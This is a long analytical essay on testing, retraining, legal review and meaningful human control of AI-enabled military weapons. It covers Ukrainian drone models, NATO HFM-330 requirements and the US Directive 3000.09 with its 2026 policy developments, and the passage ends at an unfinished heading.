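A second review of the footage works best if people label a random sample of all of it, including the streams the software ranked lowest, without seeing the model's answer. Suppose 100 targets are in view, of which people find 80 and the model finds 70. If they search independently, they will have about 56 targets in common. The model will then have detected 56 of the people's 80, or 70%, which matches its true rate. If the people look mostly where the software has drawn boxes, the overlap might be 68, and the model will seem to have detected 85%. The reliability of the ministry's 70% figure therefore depends on how independently people searched the footage, and the ministry has not described that search.

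A small random sample can catch common errors. If 5% of labels are wrong, 1,000 randomly chosen frames will usually give an estimate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. One person can label that many frames in 17 hours, at a minute each. But if only one frame in 10,000 shows an ambulance, a sample of that size has a 90% chance of containing none, so the army has to collect such cases deliberately.

Footage gathered independently of the model helps with that. A few drones could fly routes that an officer drew without consulting the software, or ground troops could photograph vehicles they have captured. Ukraine already checks another kind of intelligence in a similar way. A program called Griselda extracts reports from intercepted Russian calls and soldiers' chats, and drone crews can fly to the spot to check them.

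The team's use of separate test images is a strength, and British rules similarly require separate data for training and testing. But a test set becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between models. Suppose 20 versions all detect exactly 70% of targets, and a team tests each on the same 500 images. By luck alone, the best will score about 74%, and the team will think it has made progress. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that repeated tuning can also fit a model to the one setting where a military validates it. Some images should therefore be withheld until the final decision to release a model, and the army should replace them as the enemy changes.

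A model that moves to a new setting needs a new test. Antoniuk reports that the first product of the British agreement is meant to guard a defence site against "protestors and hostile actors". Hardly anyone who walks past a British base is hostile, so with a false-alarm rate that soldiers would accept at the front, almost every alarm at the base could be false.

Developers should release an update in stages because even good tests miss some mistakes. A new model can first run in the background alongside the old one while people examine the frames on which the two disagree. This catches new mistakes but not ones that both models make. A few units can then fly with the new model before the rest do.

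If a retrained model goes wrong, its developers need to be able to return to the old version. This requires a saved copy of the old software and a record of which model version produced each label in the dataset. Without that record, the bad model's labels will stay in the dataset because developers can't tell which ones to remove.

### When retraining calls for a new legal review

Retraining also complicates the legal review of new weapons, which the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. States have often reviewed a weapon only once, before adopting it, though some repeat the review when the weapon changes. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper from the Asser Institute, finds that repeating the review after each change is hard to apply to AI. Every retraining changes the software, often only slightly, and it is unclear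 how much change should require another review.

Kwik's more original point is that a state may need a new review even when the system has not changed. In a hypothetical case, drones mistake civilians for targets when their cameras see the pattern of a traditional garment from a certain angle. The fault was there from the start, but testers never found it. Each platoon sees one incident and dismisses it as an accident. Only someone who compares the platoons' reports can see that the incidents are related, and nobody does so for a month.

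Kwik therefore proposes that legal approval should always be provisional. Armed forces would log each system's inputs and outputs, track civilian harm, share reports between units and reopen the review when the evidence warranted it. Commanders would act without waiting for the lawyers. In the invented case, one might ground the drones and another might fly them only where surveillance had found no local civilians. Checking only for distinctive clothing would be unreasonable, because at that stage the reports would show that civilians were at risk but not why.

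Freezing a model before deployment would make it more predictable but, as Kwik accepts, less able to adapt to an enemy. He presents his scheme as good practice, not existing law, and admits that it takes people, time and money that armies may need elsewhere. The scheme also assumes that armies act in good faith, since better logs will not help a state that does not want to know whom its drones have killed.

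When a new type of drone appears in Ukraine, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then updates all its sensors remotely. A month-long legal review would leave the sensors unable to recognise the drone for most of that month.

Suppose 1,000 Russian vehicles come within view each week, and new camouflage cuts a model's detection rate from 70% to 60%. Until the model is updated, it will miss 100 more vehicles each week, some of which will kill Ukrainian soldiers. Over a four-week review, it would miss 400 more. Now suppose the update restores the old rate but also marks 1% of the 5,000 civilian vehicles in view each week as military. If the army releases the update everywhere at once, it will put 50 civilian vehicles at risk each week until somebody notices the error. If the army instead tests the update for a day and then tries it in a tenth of its units for a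 week, about 104 more Russian vehicles would be missed and five civilian ones put at risk, provided that people check what the software has marked.

This suggests reserving a full legal review for updates that allow the weapon to attack a new class of target, operate in a new kind of terrain, or attack without a pilot. A routine update for the same targets could go out once it had passed tests that the lawyers had agreed in advance, including a limit on how often the software marks civilian objects as targets. Evidence of an unexpected pattern of harm should reopen the review even if the software has not changed.

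The tests could also be quicker for some weapons than for others. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says new interceptor drones already destroy Shahed attack drones autonomously, and that one developer has automated 95% of the interception process. Delaying an update to these interceptors lets more Shaheds reach Ukrainian cities, and few civilians are in the air, although the interceptors must still recognise Ukraine's own aircraft. A drone that searches a village for vehicles could make far more kinds of mistake, so its developers should have to test updates for longer.

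## The NATO research group's requirements for human control

To test whether a system allows meaningful human control, engineers need specific requirements that the system can pass or fail. The NATO research group HFM-330 worked on this for four years, with members from defence laboratories, universities and companies in the United States, Australia and several European countries. Boardman and McNeish described its work in 2024, while the final report was still a draft. NATO published the final report in December 2025 as *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the report presents 17 possible approaches, ranging from technical design to the training of whole organisations.

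### Six dimensions of control

In the group's working description, control means that people can make "informed choices in sufficient time" to influence an AI-based system, whether to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't, immediately or later. Boardman and a colleague mentioned only the best possible operational outcomes in an earlier description for NATO. Adding prevention is an improvement, because a person who can start an attack but cannot refuse or limit one has very little control.

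Boardman and McNeish list six dimensions of this ability, each a matter of degree. People need freedom to choose among courses of action, and a way to change what the system does, either while it runs or by setting limits beforehand. They need time to take in information, decide and act. They need to understand the situation. They also need to understand the system, including where its information comes from and why it makes a recommendation, and they must be able to predict how it will behave in different circumstances.

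The Patriot shootdowns show why it helps to separate these requirements. More time would probably have saved the Tornado. It might not have helped the officer who ordered the launchers to ready before Lieutenant White's death. In Hawley's account, that officer failed to predict what the system would do next.

### Requirements with blanks

Systems engineers write compulsory requirements with the word "shall". The NATO group drafted at least one such requirement for each dimension and put square brackets around the parts that each project has to work out for itself. The table paraphrases these drafts and adds an invented test for the gun at the gate of the military base.

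| Dimension | What the system shall provide | Invented test for the gate gun |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | [Sufficient freedom of choice] for a trained person to affect its behaviour | The guard can fire, sound a warning, raise a barrier or do nothing |
| Ability to affect the system | [Sufficient functionality] to do so, and a way to limit effects, for example by time, place or action | In 1,000 trials, the gun never fires outside the marked zone |
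| Time | [Sufficient time] to understand, predict, decide and act | The guard has at least five seconds between the alert and the last useful moment to fire |
| Understanding of the situation | Information for a [sufficiently accurate] picture of the present and of any later period without supervision | When testers freeze a simulation, the guard knows whether bystanders are in the zone 19 times out of 20 |
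| Understanding of the system | Information for a [sufficiently accurate] picture of the system's state | The guard notices a blocked camera within ten seconds |
| Ability to predict | Information for predicting its behaviour with [sufficient accuracy] | The guard correctly forecasts how the gun will classify 48 of 50 recorded cars |

The group also drafted a requirement for training environments in which people can learn what the system does well and badly.

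Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as a statement that is unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary for acceptance. By that definition, the middle column contains only templates for requirements, because the group, like the British directive, leaves each project to set the figures. The group proposes what to measure but does not settle how much is enough, which is the part governments disagree about.

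Some of the values left blank are also harder to measure than others. A stopwatch can measure time, but testing whether someone can predict a machine takes many trials. A guard who mispredicts the gun 6% of the time still has about a 5% chance of predicting it correctly for all 50 cars.

Every requirement assumes an "appropriately trained" person, so the choice of test subjects could decide the result. According to Hawley, the Patriot crews often left the job before they had mastered it, and a test on the Army's best operators would not have shown this. Boardman and McNeish expect many of the tests to involve relevant users in live or simulated conditions. To make the tests fair, those users should have no more experience than the people who will routinely operate the system.

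### How many operators make "sufficient time"?

The following example is invented. Software at a base watches the surrounding roads and flags suspicious vehicles. Three alerts arrive each minute, and an operator needs 40 seconds to judge each one, which makes 120 seconds of work a minute. The project team decides that operators should be busy for at most 70% of the time, so that they can rest, talk to each other and notice things the software has missed. Each operator can then do 42 seconds of work a minute:

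operators needed = (3 × 40) ÷ (60 × 0.7) = 2.86

The base therefore needs three operators, since a team of two fails the time requirement. This number fills the blank, and an inspector can check it against the staff rota.

But the calculation uses averages, and alerts tend to bunch together. Suppose a vehicle takes 90 seconds to reach the gate after the software flags it. An alert that waits more than 50 seconds for a free operator then leaves less than the 40 seconds needed to judge it. If alerts arrive at random and the judgment time varies widely around its average, a standard formula from queueing theory gives these results:

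| Operators | Share of time busy | Alerts that wait more than 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | The queue never settles |
| 3 | 67% | 13% |
| 4 | 50% | 1.4% |

A team of three operators passes the workload test but starts too late on about one alert in eight. To judge 98% of vehicles in time, the project needs a fourth operator. A good requirement would therefore specify the longest acceptable wait as well as the workload.

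The result also depends on the 40-second figure. If the project allows 20 seconds per alert, the time officers reported spending on each name in Gaza, the alerts create only 60 seconds of work a minute and two operators are enough. An army could therefore make a weak check pass by writing a smaller number into the blank. To prevent this, testers could plant known errors among the alerts and measure what share of them operators catch at different speeds. If operators catch 30% in 20 seconds, 80% in 40 and 82% in 60, 40 seconds is easy to defend. This test is independent of the software because the testers already know the right answers.

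### Where control enters the lifecycle

The NATO group places its requirements within a longer lifecycle because a design that allows control does not guarantee that anyone will exercise it. The lifecycle starts with law, policy, doctrine and the culture of the armed forces, continues through design, testing, training, mission planning and the mission itself, and ends with a debrief. Designers are to treat the loss of human involvement as a project risk and regularly review which tasks they have given to people and which to the machine. At the debrief, people examine both how a unit used the system and how the technology performed. Boardman and McNeish consider this especially important after a model has been retrained or moved to a new setting.

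Neither the order nor the number of stages is fixed. A change of policy or battlefield can send a system back for redesign and testing, sometimes in the field. AutoPractices, a research project with a toolkit for strengthening human agency, uses nine stages, with separate ones for buying the system and for political and strategic decisions.

Britain submitted a different picture, informally called the "sunrise" diagram, to the United Nations talks in 2020. The inner layer shows six stages of a weapon's life, the middle layer gives examples of activities at each stage, and the outer layer shows wider influences such as regulation and standards. The diagram is meant to show how many people can affect a weapon's behaviour, including some who will never see it used, but it is less useful for checking whether those people did their jobs.

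Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues devised a grid that makes gaps easier to see, with three layers of control on one axis and three periods on the other. The examples below are some of those that Boardman and McNeish give.

| | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal review, national AI policy | Rules of engagement, legal advice to commanders | Evaluation of whether the policy worked |
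| Socio-technical | Training, division of tasks between people and machines | Monitoring of compliance, records of who is responsible | Incident analysis, reports of failure and misuse |
| Technical | Testing, review of training data | Limits for each mission, monitoring for unpredicted behaviour | Retraining of later versions on collected data |

An investigator could fill in the grid for a real system and look for empty cells. If Abraham's sources are right about Gaza, the incident analysis cell would be nearly empty for strikes on junior militants, because the army had stopped checking whom it had killed.

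In the bottom-right cell, retraining on collected data can turn a system's outputs into its inputs. This retraining gives people a means of control only if somebody has established what the data show. The incident analysis in the cell above could provide evidence of this if the investigators' findings reach the people who prepare the training data, but nothing in the grid ensures that they do.

### A slow loop run by people

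Heijnen and colleagues, most of whom work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, focus mainly on those connections. Their four loops are nested, with governance outermost and operation innermost, and each sets the terms for the loops inside it. Governance is the slowest loop, and they find that at present it often consists of one-off committees and debates that address particular AI systems only when public events force them to.

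The methods the group collects work at different speeds. A ban on using a system in towns, a fence around the area where it operates, or a new selection of training images takes more than a day to take effect. A soldier can change a mission within minutes by calling for a pre-arranged "play", such as surveillance of an area. A remote operator can take over a surveillance robot in less than ten seconds.

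Suppose the gate gun fires at 40 cars in a year, and six of them are delivery vans that sped up on a slope. In the kind of loop TNO proposes, investigators trace the owners and discover the mistake. Instructors add the vans to the guards' training, engineers correct the six labels, and the base commander moves the delivery entrance. Lawyers may reconsider whether the gun belongs in a city. Without these checks, the gun's log of 40 "hostile vehicles" goes straight into the next training set, and the new version rates vans on the slope as even more likely to be attackers.

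The evidence from the owners corrected the mistake in the first loop. Investigators who had read only the gun's log would have reported 40 successes to the lawyers.

If reviews are slow, someone also needs to be able to stop the system quickly. With only one review a year, all six vans would be hit before anyone changed anything. If the guard could suspend automatic firing after the first doubtful case, the review could take months without putting more drivers at risk.

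Heijnen and colleagues accept that no method can guarantee responsible behaviour in every situation. They also note that between development and operation, units need to adapt a system to a particular mission but lack methods for doing so. Taking part in reviews takes time and money, and some participants may fear that joining will seem to endorse a project they oppose. People also find it hard to put their values into words, because their judgments of right and wrong are often intuitive. The TNO team was still working out how to apply its method to realistic cases when it published the proposal, so the method's benefits are plausible but have not been measured.

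### Combined systems and changing conditions

Boardman and McNeish leave two problems open. The first is that when several systems work together, people might control each one and still lose control of the combination. This could easily happen under the time requirement. Suppose the base with three operators adds a drone that sends them two more alerts a minute, each needing 30 seconds. The drone alone would need two operators, so a team of three passes easily. But the two systems together create 180 seconds of work a minute, which keeps all three operators busy all the time. Both suppliers could truthfully report that they had met their requirement, even though the base would need five operators to stay within the 70% limit.

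Interactions between systems are harder to assess than their combined workload. The Patriot batteries that mistook White's jet for a missile made each other's reports more convincing, and no test of a single battery would have revealed that. Testers have to run the systems together, but there are far more combinations than they can try.

The other problem is reassessing control during an operation, when conditions change too fast for a normal review. The British directive requires this reassessment when the context of use changes. A commander can recheck a numerical requirement quickly. If darkness raises the judgment time from 40 to 60 seconds, three operators can handle only 2.1 alerts a minute. The commander could then have the software watch fewer roads until alerts fall to two a minute. There is no equally quick way to find out whether the operators still understand the system, particularly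 if an update has changed it since they trained.

### Can earlier decisions replace one at the moment of attack?

Any lifecycle approach raises the suspicion that armed forces will use good planning to excuse having nobody in charge later. The campaign group Article 36 responded to the paper behind the sunrise diagram in its *Letter to the UK government*, raising the concern that British policy might focus disproportionately on early research and development. The UK government later assured the United Nations that the lifecycle approach does not shift accountability from commanders to developers. In its view, developers must give commanders a system they can rely on in a way that helps them remain accountable.

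One reason to look beyond the moment of attack is that human control at that moment is often weak. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides judgment among designers, commanders and operators, and suggests that operators may have the least control. They can tire, trust the machine too much or fail to keep up with it. But they are the only ones who can watch the system in action and stop it. The article therefore calls on states to specify who exercises judgment, when and where, which makes it harder for anyone to claim that somebody else was responsible.

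An essay from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, goes further. It describes human control of some autonomous weapons as nearly impossible at the time of use, and places most of that control in political decisions and early research. Under this approach, investigators would work back through the logs after a failure to find who was responsible, as they do after an air crash. The comparison is helpful, but it makes armed forces look more open than they are. Air crash investigators usually publish their findings, whereas the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Minab school nine months after the strike. Tracing responsibility afterwards also protects no one unless the findings change later decisions.

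The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) makes the most developed case that weapons can attack without human supervision and still be under meaningful human control. He objects to the demand, from Article 36 and others, for control over each individual attack. He quotes Human Rights Watch, which openly concludes that only a ban can guarantee such control. Wood considers the demand a disguised ban that would also prohibit missile defences that armed forces have used for decades.

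In Wood's alternative, people control the weapon by setting limits before launch. Some limits are physical. For example, a drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Others restrict the time and place of the attack or the kinds of target, or require a certain number of sensors to agree before the weapon fires. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set these rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that control requires people only in the policy loop.

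His main example is an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A responsible commander would keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when few civilians drive heavy vehicles. If a hypothetical area contains ten tanks and ten heavy civilian vehicles by day, and the weapon attacks them all, half the vehicles it attacks are civilian. If only one civilian vehicle is there at night, the share falls to 9%. An extra sensor that recognises 80% of civilian vehicles would reduce it to about 2%.

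But suppose that 20 families flee through the area that night on tractors. Even with the extra sensor, the weapon would attack about four of them along with the ten tanks, and 29% of its targets would be civilian. The commander might see the convoy on another screen but be unable to intervene. Limits set in advance are based on what people knew at launch, so they work only while that remains true. If there is a 1% chance each hour that civilians arrive unexpectedly, the chance that they arrive is about 0.2% over ten minutes and 21% over a day.

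Wood partly anticipates this. He thinks precautions must increase with the time and distance between launch and impact, and that responsible use requires narrow limits on both area and duration. He assumes that commanders are competent and act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He does not claim that armed forces should use every weapon that meets his standard.

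Wood's idea of control is still very permissive. On his account, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has control of it but is using it negligently. A commander who knowingly risks hitting a bulldozer also has control, even if the weapon hits one. Wood compares this to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building without knowing exactly who is inside. This usefully keeps blame with the person who acted, but proving control then does little to show whether the attack was acceptable. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) criticises a similar Dutch view that control at the planning stage, the "wider loop", is enough.

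The NATO group's requirements could help narrow this dispute. They allow people to set limits in advance, but a commander must also have a sufficiently accurate understanding of the likely situation in which the system will act unsupervised. A commander can probably meet that requirement for a ship's gun on the open sea over the next ten minutes. It would be very hard to meet for a drone searching a town overnight, where the commander should at least keep a working link and the power to call off the attack. Armies could measure how long a forecast of civilian movements stays accurate.

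Wood also argues that a person at the moment of decision can make matters worse. He contrasts systems that extend a person's will with systems to which people hand over their will. He thinks targeting software is often the second kind, because it makes a recommendation first and the person then reasons from it. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds may exercise less judgment than one who spends an hour deciding where to let an autonomous weapon operate. Research on automation bias gives his argument considerable support.

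Commanders can also hand over their judgment at the planning stage. If software proposes the area, the targets and the time, and a planner accepts them all, then the weapon carries out the software's recommendation as much as the planner's intention. The missiles that struck the Minab school apparently hit the places people had chosen. Stricter control over the missiles in flight would not have helped unless someone had also received evidence that the building was a school.

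## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

American policy has long allowed something close to what Wood proposes. The armed forces may field a weapon that selects and attacks targets with nobody supervising it, as long as people can exercise enough judgment over its use and senior officials approve. The rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds the whole department. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from November 2012.

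The directive bans no type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters this when the department released the revised version, which he called "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, published an annotated copy in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Horowitz and Scharre had warned in their 2015 paper that "meaningful human control" could become a catchphrase if nobody defined it. The American directive doesn't define its main phrase either.

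### Judgment without a person in the loop

The Department of Defense requires that a weapon's design let the people who command and operate it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This duty falls mainly on designers. Other rules require the people who use a weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war, and require the armed service that owns it to certify that its operators have the training to exercise judgment.

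The directive cannot require a person in the loop, because it covers autonomous weapons, which work without one. In the operator-supervised subtype, a person can step in and stop an attack. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. If a person had to approve every attack, the policy would allow only semi-autonomous weapons, and its procedure for approving autonomous weapons would be unnecessary.

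With an autonomous weapon, people exercise their judgment before it selects a target, when they decide where, for how long and against what kinds of target to use it. A captain who sets a ship's gun to automatic on the open sea has exercised judgment over every missile it then destroys. British policy requires human involvement that achieves meaningful human control, but the American standard does not, and a commander could meet it hours before the weapon finds anything to attack.

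The department deliberately left the meaning of "appropriate" open. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement in which the United States told the United Nations that the appropriate level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates.

The directive requires displays to show operators clearly which actions they have to take and which the system will take by itself. In Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown, an officer ordered the launchers to ready without realising that one of them would then fire. A display that met this requirement might have prevented that.

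### Limits that depend on the commander's intentions

A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Engineers must therefore ensure, for example, that a drone doesn't keep searching for targets after it drifts out of its assigned area.

The directive constrains commanders much less. Suppose one commander sends a drone to search 4 square kilometres for 20 minutes, and another sends one to search 400 square kilometres for 24 hours. The second drone covers 100 times the area for 72 times as long. If civilians appear at a constant rate per square kilometre per hour, it will encounter 7,200 times as many of them. Both drones comply with the directive as long as each stays within the limits its commander intended.

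The duty to prevent mistakes also depends on what commanders and operators intend. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that they "did not intend to be the targets", including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that lead to such engagements. "Minimise" here means reducing them "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is sensible, since a weapon has to be usable, but the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable. The department evidently saw a need for such figures, because it made one of its under secretaries responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

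Intentions can also rest on false information, which is the larger difficulty. The directive is designed to catch weapons that deviate from orders, but in Gaza and Minab the reported failures were mostly in the information behind the orders. Civilian deaths from such a failure might still count as excessive collateral damage, but testing the weapon would not reveal the cause.

### Who has to approve a weapon

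Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The main points they must verify are as follows.

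| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations with the actual displays, doctrine and training have shown that people can exercise it |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
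| Testing | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Correction | No separate item | Engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to fix unintended behaviour |
| Monitoring | No separate item | Someone is watching for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review, though they still need testing, legal review and a design that allows human judgment:

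- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships by attacking objects, not people, during sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that attack objects to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, for example by jamming them.

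The second exemption would probably cover Patriot in automatic mode, since its operators supervise it, it defends bases, and its intended targets are missiles. If the Army proposed Patriot today, the system that killed three friendly aircrew in 2003 could therefore be fielded without these officials reviewing it. The exemption makes sense where missiles are nearly the only things in the sky, but it does not require that to be the case.

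The third exemption is looser than the second because the attack on the uncrewed vessel does not have to be sudden or massed. It will also cover more weapons as the armed forces buy more drones and robot boats.

The first exemption depends on what the weapon is *intended* to do, which may differ from what it is able to do. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, but an operator makes the final decision to engage, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. A drone like this can count as semi-autonomous because of how people choose to operate it. The directive guards against abuse of the exemption by requiring the review for any weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and by barring commanders in the field from using or modifying an exempt weapon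 outside its exemption without approval.

In cases of "urgent military need", any official involved in the senior review can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it. The directive doesn't define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to disclose it. The waiver covers only the senior review and its criteria, so the testing rules and the general requirement for human judgment still apply. But without the review, no senior official has to confirm that the weapon meets them.

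It is hard to tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. A Pentagon official was asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, and declined to discuss individual systems. According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department saw the 2012 review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems in general. Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) thought the revision made the path to approval clearer. If so, the old directive may have restrained developers mostly because it confused them, and the 2023 version removed some of that restraint without adding a ban.

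### Weapons that change after they enter service

The Department of Defense requires that after a weapon's first operational tests, "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E" (verification and validation, and test and evaluation). These checks are meant to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must also look for operating states the system could not previously be in and examine how it behaves in each.

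Testers must confirm that the algorithms in weapons with AI "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Ukraine's experience with decoys and camouflage shows why an army would want this, although fast retraining can also spread wrong labels faster. The American retests, like the British ones, mainly check whether anything has become worse, so they could miss a mistake the model has always made.

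A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, "substantially differ" from those for the version already approved. Training data is not on the list, so a developer could argue that retraining changes only a model's parameters, not its algorithm. The directive doesn't settle whether that is right.

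Small updates can also add up. Suppose each monthly update randomly changes how a weapon classifies 2% of the objects it sees. No single update looks substantial, but after 20 of them the weapon will have changed its classification of about a third of all objects (1 − 0.98²⁰) at least once. The directive at least sets the right baseline, which is the version officials approved rather than last month's, but somebody still has to make the comparison.

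The directive has no separate rule for weapons that learn while in use, the kind that most worries the ICRC. Under a strict reading, everything such a weapon learned would be a further change that needed testing, which would make learning in the field impractical. Under a looser reading, engineers could test the learning method once and treat whatever the weapon learned afterwards as part of the approved system. A revised directive should say which reading applies.

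The directive comes closest to addressing feedback loops in the senior review before fielding, which checks that monitoring is in place for changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. A model's own labels coming back as training data would be such a change. But exempt weapons do not go through this review. A drone whose pilot picks the target and whose software guides the final approach is exempt because it is semi-autonomous, and the general monitoring rule that covers it mentions changes in design and surroundings but not in data.

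### Software that only recommends targets

The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it excludes mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies governed cyber capabilities. Maven helped planners choose targets in Iran but does not fire weapons itself, so it falls outside the directive unless the department decides to treat it as part of a weapon.

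The directive's testing rules apply when a weapon's own computer suggests targets to its operator and ranks the ones the operator selects but, oddly, not when a planning system at headquarters does the same for thousands of targets. AI inside a weapon has to pass rigorous tests, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is too broad when it reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or how to test it. The article is correct about software that only advises.

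In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, commanders offer assurances that AI is meant to support the steps from finding a target to striking it, not control them. The directive does not make that distinction a rule for planning software.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to treat the whole software chain that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Even then, the chain would be exempt from senior review as long as people approve the targets, because it would count as a semi-autonomous weapon. It would, however, have to pass realistic tests, use data sources that staff can audit, and show its users which tasks it performs. That last requirement might have helped the staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

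### The update ordered in June 2026

Pressure to change the policy grew early in 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March.

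On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to speed up military AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. The new version must respect the chain of command and reflect the rapid progress of AI. The order does not mention human judgment over the use of force, but it requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it. If the Pentagon interpreted "outcomes" literally, it would have to find out what its weapons had hit, which the 2023 directive does not plainly require.

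A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of a hasty rewrite. Gallego (2026) worried that it might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. One of his six questions, as listed by the Office of Senator Gallego, was how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from killing American troops by mistake. He also asked whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might deliberately provoke an accident to turn allies against hosting American forces.

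The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 text is the latest public one. An unpublished update is possible, and the president's order also provides for a classified annex.

### What Congress and the Pentagon are planning

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the yearly defence policy bill, which would put much of the directive into law. The provisions, which Liang describes, mostly follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

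| Subject | Directive of 2023 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | The design allows appropriate judgment | The same, plus supervision and a way to intervene or stop the system |
| Manual control | Clear procedures to switch functions on and off | Fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control |
| Records | Data sources that staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
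| Failures | Monitoring of each weapon | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No rule | No use of AI or autonomy to decide on a launch or detonation |

A strict reading of the supervision requirement would rule out a drone that picks its own targets after jamming cuts its link, because nobody could watch or stop it. The committee probably did not mean that, since it largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its wording could require only that the controls be built in, without guaranteeing that they will work in every battle.

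The repository may be the most useful of these ideas, because it would let someone compare reports from different units, as Kwik recommends. Suppose a fault causes one dangerous error in 500 attacks, and 20 units each carry out 50 attacks a month. A single unit would see the error about once every ten months, but the 20 units together would see it about twice a month. The comparison works only if the units notice the errors and report them.

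The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's office of operational testing, which the 2023 directive already relies on heavily. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A rule that requires realistic tests won't achieve much if there are too few people to run them.

None of this is law yet. The House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on 5 June, would direct the Pentagon to update its policy with many of the same issues in mind but would leave it more discretion. The committee's summary also lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. On 8 December both chambers released versions of the bill, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that they had not resolved their differences.

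The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising around these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports obtaining a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Creating such a command requires legislation, and the Senate Armed Services Committee would permit one. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

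The plan exposes a gap in the directive. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and the Pentagon is talking to Congress about giving it powers to acquire weapons. The 2023 text requires the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command to design weapons that allow for human judgment, test them and submit them for review. Other combatant commands have duties only as users of weapons. Unless the Pentagon adds the new command to the first group, its duties as a developer could be the least clear of any headquarters, even though it would build the most autonomous weapons.

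### Whether "appropriate" is enough

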